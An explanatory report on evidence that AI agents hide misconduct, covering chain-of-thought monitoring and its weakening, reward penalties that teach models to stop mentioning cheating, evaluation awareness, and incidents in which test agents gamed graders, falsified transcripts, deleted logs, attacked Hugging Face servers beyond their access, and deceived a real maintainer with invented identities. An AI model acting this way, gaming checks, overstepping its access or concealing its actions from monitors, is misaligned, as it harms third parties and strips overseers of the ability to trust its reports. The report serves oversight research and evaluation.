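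Only some of these flags would involve concealment. OpenAI's definition of severe misconduct includes deleting data without approval as well as disabling a monitoring system. In all four examples OpenAI describes, Astra took more access than the user had given it, and hiding was not the main problem. Less serious flags were much more common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that became rarer.

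However, the monitor judged misconduct from the chain of thought, and OpenAI's other tests show that Astra's chain of thought is less revealing than its predecessor's. If the two models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have produced these counts by catching 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe misconduct and 37% of Astra's. A drop that steep seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference. Test recognition does not seem to be the main cause, because Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test.

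The table shows how Astra compares with its predecessor across the different kinds of test.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified labels in Apollo's project | Elicited propensity | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Severe flags in simulated coding work | Spontaneous propensity (all misconduct) | 73 of 54,218 tasks | 34 of 54,218 tasks |
| Control over its own reasoning | Capability | 16.1% | 60.9% |

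Astra appears less inclined to deceive than GPT-5.6 Sol, but better able to do so. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra mainly on the first finding. However, some of the evidence for that finding comes from monitors that read Astra's reasoning, and Astra's greater control over its reasoning makes those monitors less reliable.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers might be able to tell from a model's internal activity whether it meant to hide something. They can record the numbers a model computes between reading a text and writing one, and link some patterns in those numbers, called features, to concepts. If a feature for concealment is active while an agent edits a log, the agent may be representing the edit as concealment, regardless of what it writes in its reasoning.

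Anthropic found that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes edited a software project's change history to erase evidence of prohibited actions, according to the news site Claw Times, which summarises the system card. These versions also deliberately scored low on some evaluations. During these incidents, internal features associated with "concealment", "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding detection" were active. A few incidents do not show how often these early versions behaved this way.

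The features make an innocent explanation, such as a clumsy edit, less likely but don't rule it out. A concealment feature might also be active when a model reads about hiding something or decides against it. A stronger test would compare the edits with similar but harmless ones, and suppress the feature to see whether the agent stopped hiding what it had done.

Anthropic used a stricter scoring method for Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence for a given internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires a link between the state and a concrete choice by the model. On this scale, 43% of the audit transcripts showed evaluation awareness that shaped a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. The same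 objection would apply to a concealment score, since an agent could think about hiding a mistake and then report it.

### What penalising suspect reasoning does

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model to solve coding tasks. The model found ways to pass without solving them, and it often described its plan openly in its chain of thought. The researchers then had a second model read this reasoning and lowered the first model's reward whenever the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The first model still cheated in many cases but stopped mentioning it, so the monitor that read its reasoning no longer caught most of the cheating.

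This can happen because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most points. Suppose cheating earns 1 point, an honest attempt at a hard task earns 0.3 on average, and reasoning that reveals cheating loses 1. Open cheating then earns a total of 0, so training favours cheating without mentioning it, which still earns 1. As with the training audits described earlier, this doesn't require the model to weigh any risks.

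Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if this leaves some bad behaviour uncorrected. OpenAI's later experience suggests that this restraint may not be enough. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent during training. Yet Astra's chain of thought reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra's control over what it writes there grew during training.

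OpenAI has not identified the cause. It found that the extra control went along with a greater ability to solve problems without writing out reasoning, so part of the change may come from the model being more capable and needing fewer written steps. Most of the loss in ease of monitoring came from shorter or empty reasoning. When Astra wrote longer reasoning, it was mostly about as easy to monitor as its predecessor.

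Some of the loss was subtler. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe a workaround as a normal way to organise code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often stated outright that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI compares Astra's behaviour to motivated reasoning, in which people talk themselves into what they already want to do, and doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment. If that is right, Astra didn't intend to mislead a monitor, but the monitor was still more likely to miss the cheating.

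The loss matters most for misconduct that looks innocent in an action log, such as deliberately doing poor research. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases, where the reasoning is the main sign of misconduct.

### How models change when they know about a monitor

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to predict that the basis for overseeing AI systems would erode unless developers acted. AISI published test results on the same question in December. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

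One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in real use.

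AISI tested whether models could leave an isolated simulated environment, using a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the least protected version of the environment, the model left without triggering an alert in 45% of runs, excluding the 64% in which it refused to try. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. The monitor read only the models' actions. Because the researchers asked the model to leave, the result measures its capability, and only the frequent refusals come close to being evidence of its propensity.

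AISI also compared models' behaviour with and without a monitor, and found that it sometimes changed when they were observed. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI saw a similar effect in its own tests, where just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to write disproportionately little reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react this way.

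An agent may write less under observation for reasons other than concealment. It might treat a note about a monitor as a request to be brief, or have nothing to hide on that task. The change is more suspicious if it occurs mainly when the agent breaks a rule. OpenAI describes some of Astra's behaviour as an attempt to evade monitoring, prompted only by the knowledge that a monitor was present. That would be evidence of a propensity to conceal, unlike the results of OpenAI's tests in which Astra was told to hide.

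A clearer experiment would give the same tasks to two groups of agents, tell only one group about a monitor, and secretly keep complete records of both. If the agents that know about the monitor break fewer rules, the monitor deters them. If they break just as many but disclose less, knowing about the monitor has only led them to hide their misconduct. The number of violations caught could not by itself distinguish deterrence from concealment, as in the earlier deterrence example.

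AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. In the isolation test, the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system, so it depends on the agent and the task as well as the monitor. A monitor that was adequate for last year's model could therefore be inadequate for a newer one.

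### Why a measured rate is a minimum

When an evaluator misses some hidden breaches, the measured rate is below the true one unless false alarms make up the difference. For example, if 2% of an agent's runs contain a hidden breach and the evaluator finds three-quarters of them with no false alarms, the measured rate is 1.5%. AISI therefore describes its cheating figures as lower-bound estimates. It revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified by hand.

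That check is useful, but it probably makes the monitor look better than it is, because the hand-picked examples are ones that a person recognised as cheating. Subtler cases never enter the test set, so the monitor's failures to catch them aren't counted. The Fable 5.2 runs that peralice almost dismissed as false alarms show how easily a person can miss such cases.

The size of the gap depends on what the evaluator can check independently. Apollo could compare Astra's labels with the correct ones, so a false label would show up even if the model explained it plausibly. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to detect, because the evaluator doesn't know how well the model could have done. A measured rate of zero would therefore be very weak evidence that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried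 to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

A second monitor only partly helps in estimating how many breaches go undetected. Suppose one monitor finds 40 hidden breaches, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first monitor found two-thirds of the second one's cases, so if the two work independently, it probably finds about two-thirds of all cases, which puts the total at about 60. Together the monitors found 50, so they missed about 10. But this calculation assumes that a breach hidden from one monitor is no harder than any other for the second to find, and skilful concealment is likely to defeat both. Breaches that neither monitor could find would not change any of the three counts, so the estimate would stay at 60 however many there were.

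## Incidents in which agents under test hid what they did

Planned tests mostly find the kinds of misconduct their designers thought to look for. Incidents can show what agents do when they run for several days on real systems and interact with each other, conditions that few planned tests provide.

An incident can't show how often agents hide what they did, because investigators usually read only the records of agents that took part. Suppose 30 of 1,000 agents break a rule and 15 of those hide it. An investigator who reads only those 30 agents' records will find concealment in half of them, although only 1.5% of all the agents hid anything.

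### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test described earlier. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service that other agents could reach. Others replied, and the exchange grew into a message board.

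Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

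About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, but had not built it to demonstrate misbehaviour. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Sol's share was higher in METR's main set of board users, at 122 of 1,196 transcripts (about 10%). The reports don't give the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model, so these shares don't show which model was more likely to join.

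Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't exploit 30–40% of the target programs through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others. Impossibility may not explain the whole difference, because agents with hard tasks also worked longer and had more time to find the board.

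### What the agents tried to hide

Within about four hours of the first message, agents on the board had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the assigned weakness. Their instructions said they would fail if they used any other method. They could submit these flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and see how they got them.

The agents therefore wanted to hide how they had obtained the flag. They also wanted to hide that they had seen it before supposedly capturing it, because they expected the scorer to look for its first appearance. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began, most activity on the board was aimed at making cheating look legitimate.

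METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. Far fewer agents succeeded in falsifying anything; the 96 transcripts with falsified entries mentioned earlier make up about 7% of the set. In one of them, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows a different word.

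That 7% is a share of the agents that used the board, not of all the agents in the test. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, for example, 96 would be about 0.3% of them, but METR could not check the other agents for falsification because it did not have their transcripts. At least a dozen agents developed the methods and shared them on the board, and most of the others were trying out what they had read there, so the 96 transcripts do not represent 96 independent decisions to deceive. The true count is probably somewhat higher than 96, because METR's automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the board.

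The falsifications were small, easily spotted trials, and METR found no agent that had used one to pass its task. But many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks something external ended their runs before they could submit their work. The trials may have been preparation for larger deceptions that the agents never had time to attempt.

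Agents also tried to hide their earlier actions by editing or deleting logs they could reach, though they usually understood that a scorer would probably use a different record. One agent reasoned, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." METR found no case of an agent removing an earlier entry from the transcripts METR examined.

OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the flag it already had. But the agents believed their transcripts would be checked. They cheated anyway, and this belief gave them a reason to hide the cheating and gave many of them a reason to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

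### Whom they tried to deceive

One of the seven questions METR had agreed to investigate was whether the agents actively concealed their actions. The agents were highly motivated to deceive the automated scorer. They also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step, but they rarely discussed avoiding detection by people.

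The clearest exceptions involved people at the organisations under attack. One agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as a diagnostic test, the deception that one of METR's AI analysts summarised too charitably. Another agent considered keeping a method off the board, apparently because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw it relied on.

The lack of reasoning about people could mean that the agents were willing to let people see what they had done. It could also mean that they didn't expect anyone to look, and so had no reason to plan for it. For most of the incident, they would have been right that no one was looking.

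The agents' openness in their chain of thought is also hard to interpret, because a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why the agents made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers don't read it. If so, they may be less open on a task where they expect someone to check.

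### Why they joined in

METR had AI analysts classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Another agent had assigned work to 25 of them, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it notes that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart.

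Some agents risked their own success to help the group. Early attempts to falsify records seem to have crashed several agents' runs, and agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to give up its chance of success, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to volunteer, although some volunteers thought they were "poisoned" and had already lost their chance.

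The agents generally understood that the attack went beyond their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and at least one refused to take part. Most carried on, and one gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical objections did occasionally stop agents from acting. One agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. Both were using a system that agents had broken into, so they seem to have treated deceiving a person as more serious than attacking a computer.

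### How much the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. The investigators then had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They later worked out that these covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack, and OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the new set.

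METR learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified their records. An earlier search for deception had missed it. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published report would probably have described agents that wanted to alter their transcripts but omitted the 96 cases in which they succeeded. A short investigation that finds no concealment is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

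The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. That period left out agents' use of similar message boards during training since May and their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. METR could not rule out that agents succeeded in altering older records after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR could not run the internal research model, so it could not test how the model would behave if, for example, its instructions said that nobody would read the transcript.

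Another weakness was that the AI agents that read most of the transcripts for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR did not catch the model lying about what it read, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A useful check would be to have another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts and compare the results.

The agents had been trying to falsify the transcripts themselves, so the 96 known cases could be only the clumsy ones, with more skilful falsifications still undetected. METR considers this unlikely because it found no cases of intermediate skill, which it would expect to see if some agents could hide all trace of their tampering.

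### OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as METR. OpenAI agreed that the agents were trying to deceive automated graders and found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Its report only partly confirms METR's findings, because METR's investigation informed it and both drew on OpenAI's records.

OpenAI and the investigators differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that the agents could already generate the flag for any task and were mainly trying to learn how to trick the scorer. METR's classification supports the investigators' view for most agents, but OpenAI's description better fits the roughly 30% that were mainly looking for solutions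 or records.

The accounts also appear to conflict over whether any falsification worked. According to OpenAI, the attempts it saw all failed to change the records that its graders and monitors end up reading, but METR found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one METR received. OpenAI may also mean that the transcripts still contained enough to expose the deception, because they recorded the steps the agents had to take before falsifying an entry. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so its own report does not address the discrepancy.

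OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but its own timeline makes the combination look less rare. Agents had used an improvised message board during training in May. In late June, agents in an earlier round of ExploitGym took control of the same internal service. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced some of that activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

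OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, so it is weaker evidence than a successful detection during a new incident.

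### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI asked for the outside investigation, set its dates and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim quotes from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changed the emphasis and tone.

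METR acknowledges that it was also influenced less directly, because it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in after future incidents. It says these considerations affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions.

There are also good reasons to trust the findings. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. When the first sets of transcripts proved incomplete, METR said so in its drafts, and OpenAI supplied a better set. The final report was also unflattering to OpenAI, since it revealed the falsified records and described hundreds of agents knowingly joining an attack.

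The investigators therefore seem to have reached their conclusions fairly independently, but without full control over what they could examine. Their account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is more reliable than any inference about what happened outside those dates. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents. METR describes the main instructions but does not reproduce them, so outsiders can't judge how the exact wording affected the agents.

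### The message board on a public wiki

Von Arx and colleagues reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had shared answers on a public wiki, also without permission. Posting answers where anyone can read them is not concealment in itself, but it would be if the agents disguised their messages or lied about where an answer had come from.

The same distinction applies to the boards inside OpenAI. The first message that OpenAI found, from May, was only a request for a missing file. The board used in the Hugging Face attack also began with a request for help. It became a means of concealment when agents started using it to work out how to falsify their records.

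### AISI's own testing incident

In late July, an agent tried to deceive people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

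In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used the accounts of several people it had invented to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

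Agents used both the false identities and the edits to conceal things from people rather than from a scorer. The finding that OpenAI's agents rarely tried to deceive people may therefore not hold for other models or tests. Some of the other actions were unauthorized but not hidden. For example, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge.

Mythos 5 may not have known that the people were real. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its deception would be closer to the lies vending agents told simulated suppliers. The lesson for testers is much the same either way, because the maintainer was a real person.

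Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but some features of the test encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended task. The instructions also did not forbid social engineering. But AISI found similar conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

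AISI reviewed all 122 runs, including those without misconduct. It found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are not reliable rates for the two models, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, so one run could influence later ones. The counts also cover all unsanctioned actions, so the share of runs that involved concealment would be smaller.

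AISI was investigating its own test, and it plans to have an outside review by METR. It has also tested for similar attacks in simulations, where researchers can repeat a situation without involving real people. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

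## How far test results carry over to deployment

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code affected real people, but they did so during tests. A test result carries over to deployment if the same agent would do the same thing about as often in ordinary use, which depends on how closely the test resembles that use.

### What has to match

A test needs to match the deployment in the model, its instruction, its incentives, the other parties it deals with, the oversight, and what the model believes about its situation. A mismatch matters only if the behaviour depends on that condition, but earlier results suggest that it can depend on all six. Different models behaved differently in the same Arena games, and Opus 4.8 joined cartels there only when another agent invited it. The wording of the instruction, pressure from a boss, and a regulator's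 veto all changed the pricing agents' prices. Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told that it was in a benchmark.

In tests before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, METR (2026) detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had run with the same agent program. METR believes that the prompts built into such a program, as well as the model's own tendencies, can influence the cheating rate.

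The table checks the two main groups of tests against the list.

| What must match | Vending simulations | Concealment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mostly versions that customers can use | Sometimes unreleased, or without the usual safeguards |
| Instruction | Maximise profit, with no mention of the law | Anything from ordinary work to an order to hide something |
| Incentives | One score, and in some games a threat of shutdown | Sometimes a task with no honest solution |
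| Other parties | AI rivals, simulated customers and suppliers | Often none, or simulated people |
| Oversight | A management that never acts | Often a monitor like those in real use |
| Beliefs | Some models recognise the simulation | Some models suspect a test of their conduct |

The vending simulations resemble real deployment most closely in the model being tested and least in the other parties and the oversight. A real shop's competitor may be a person who refuses to fix prices and sends the email to a regulator. Fable 5 formed 9 cartels in 12 runs, but this is not an estimate of how often it would form them if it ran real shops. Most of the differences probably make cartels more frequent in the simulations, because the simulations supply willing partners and no punishment.

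The concealment tests vary much more in how closely they resemble deployment. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 real coding tasks is close to deployment on most of the listed points, while a test that orders the model to hide sabotage resembles only a deployment in which somebody gives that order. In AISI's testing incident, the model ran without safeguards that, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company deploys with general-release models such as Fable 5. An ordinary customer would therefore have had trouble recreating the situation.

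### How often models recognise a test

Evaluators can change most of these conditions directly, but they have much less control over what the model believes and can't easily measure it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the original reasoning for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment. They also counted reasoning about how the model was being overseen or graded, which they call metagaming.

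| Origin of the transcript | Judged a test when asked | Stated suspicion of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert misconduct | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The last row shows why stated awareness is a poor measure. GPT-5.2 identified every cheating test when asked, but raised the suspicion unprompted in only 1.2% of them. The true level of awareness probably lies between those figures, because a model can recognise a test without writing so, and it may be able to recognise a test but never consider whether it is in one. The model's judgements relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

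GPT-5.2 also mistook about one in nineteen real conversations for tests. In many of these, users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. So a model in deployment can also wrongly believe it is being tested, which matters if it behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real.

Measured rates of evaluation awareness are much higher in newer models. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's measure, which counts only awareness that shaped a choice, was 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema reports figures of 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, and says Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. The 96% and 43% figures are compatible because a model can consider that it might be in an evaluation and then ignore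 that possibility when it makes a choice.

The increase has appeared in models from more than one developer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. OpenAI found that reasoning of this kind increased while it trained models to be more capable, so a developer may increase it unintentionally.

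Stated awareness of being tested can also fall. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found it in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's later figure for GPT-6 Astra was between 41% and 51%. The drop could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol suspected fewer tests, or that it wrote about its suspicions less often.

### Bias in both directions

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this evaluation awareness as one of the problems with the company's tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that newer models can often tell they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. For this reason, OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use. Apollo Research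 (2026) describes the worst case, a deceptive model that recognises tests, looks harmless in all of them and acts differently once deployed.

A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks that nobody real will suffer. During a vending run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", which was true. Andon Labs reports that the model's excuses for misbehaviour were often based on this kind of awareness. Similarly, a person who bankrupts a friend in a board game may not treat people that way in business. If Fable 5 was reasoning in the same way, it would collude less in a real shop than it did in the simulation.

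The two biases can make a measured rate nearly useless. Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 runs a model suspects it might be in a test, and that it misbehaves in 10 runs overall, a rate of 1%. If suspicion makes it behave perfectly, all 10 cases come from the 40 runs without suspicion, and its rate in real use could be 25%. If it misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real, all 10 come from the other 960, and its rate in real use could be zero. An evaluator could narrow this range by reporting the two groups separately, as OpenAI did when it left out the coding tasks in which a model mentioned a test. This works only if the model states its suspicions, and the unsuspicious runs may also be easier or shorter than the rest.

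In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations, although the reverse would be more expected. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

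Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the results. Telling them the test's objective had a large effect, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

This may explain why a single added line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line revealed the test and also described the benchmark as one that "measures agent behaviour", which comes close to naming the objective. The same explanation may apply to the vending results. Andon tells its agents that it will judge them only on their bank balance, so an agent that suspects a test has good reason to think the test is about making money. The same agent might refuse to fix prices if it thought Andon was testing its honesty. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how agents act under these two beliefs.

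Fable 5.2's results on other tests fit this account too. On a benchmark built to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments, and that its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that the model lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 and has mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps.

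### Whether the belief causes the behaviour

If a model misbehaves only because it thinks its victims are simulated, convincing it that they are real should stop the misbehavior. AISI tried this after the incident in which Mythos 5 used invented identities against a real software maintainer and called the people it was targeting "personas".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) returned the model to the point just before the attack, this time with simulated tools. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers added to that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

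After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models compared without a similar gap between its answers and its actions.

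Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. Its grounds for thinking that the maintainer was fictional were poor. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the idea that the model was in a simulation. On this account, the model used that belief as an excuse for an attack it was going to make anyway, so correcting the belief would change little.

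One weakness of the experiment, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the follow-up runs were simulated, so a model that suspected a simulation was right, whatever the edited summary said. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

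Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. Awareness of being tested may also explain its refusals to fix prices in the vending games, though probably not entirely. Anthropic's measure of this awareness rose only from 32% to 36% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, while the share of games with collusion fell from 100% to zero.

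AISI's researchers recommend that evaluators count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Some models also say this in deployment, so they could use the same excuse there. The rule is sensible for deciding whether a model has a problem, but it doesn't help much with estimating how often the model would misbehave. Fable 5's remark about its customers should lower confidence that the model would treat real customers well, but the remark can't be used to estimate how many of them it would cheat.

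In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act "as if the consequences may be real". If training achieved this, predicting the model's behavior would no longer depend on whether it recognized a test. Mythos 5's runs suggest that Anthropic had not achieved this by mid-2026.

Evaluators can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo did this by altering models' reasoning, which made covert actions more common. Evaluators of Claude Mythos Preview instead changed the model's internal activity during a test. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to internal activity, because a model's reasoning doesn't show awareness that the model never writes down. But a model with altered internal activity is not quite the model that customers will use, so this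 method improves the test on one of the six conditions while worsening it on another.

### Replaying real use

Williams and colleagues started from real conversations instead of making an invented test more convincing. They took users' conversations with one model, removed everything after a certain message, and had a newer, unreleased model write the next reply. A grading program then counted the misbehaviour. The researchers used the count to forecast misbehaviour after release, and could check the forecast once the model was out. They used about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Replayed conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did (see the awareness figures above).

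Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half between models and a comparison was possible, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, while a standard set of difficult prompts did so 7 times. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, mainly because many of them hardly changed.

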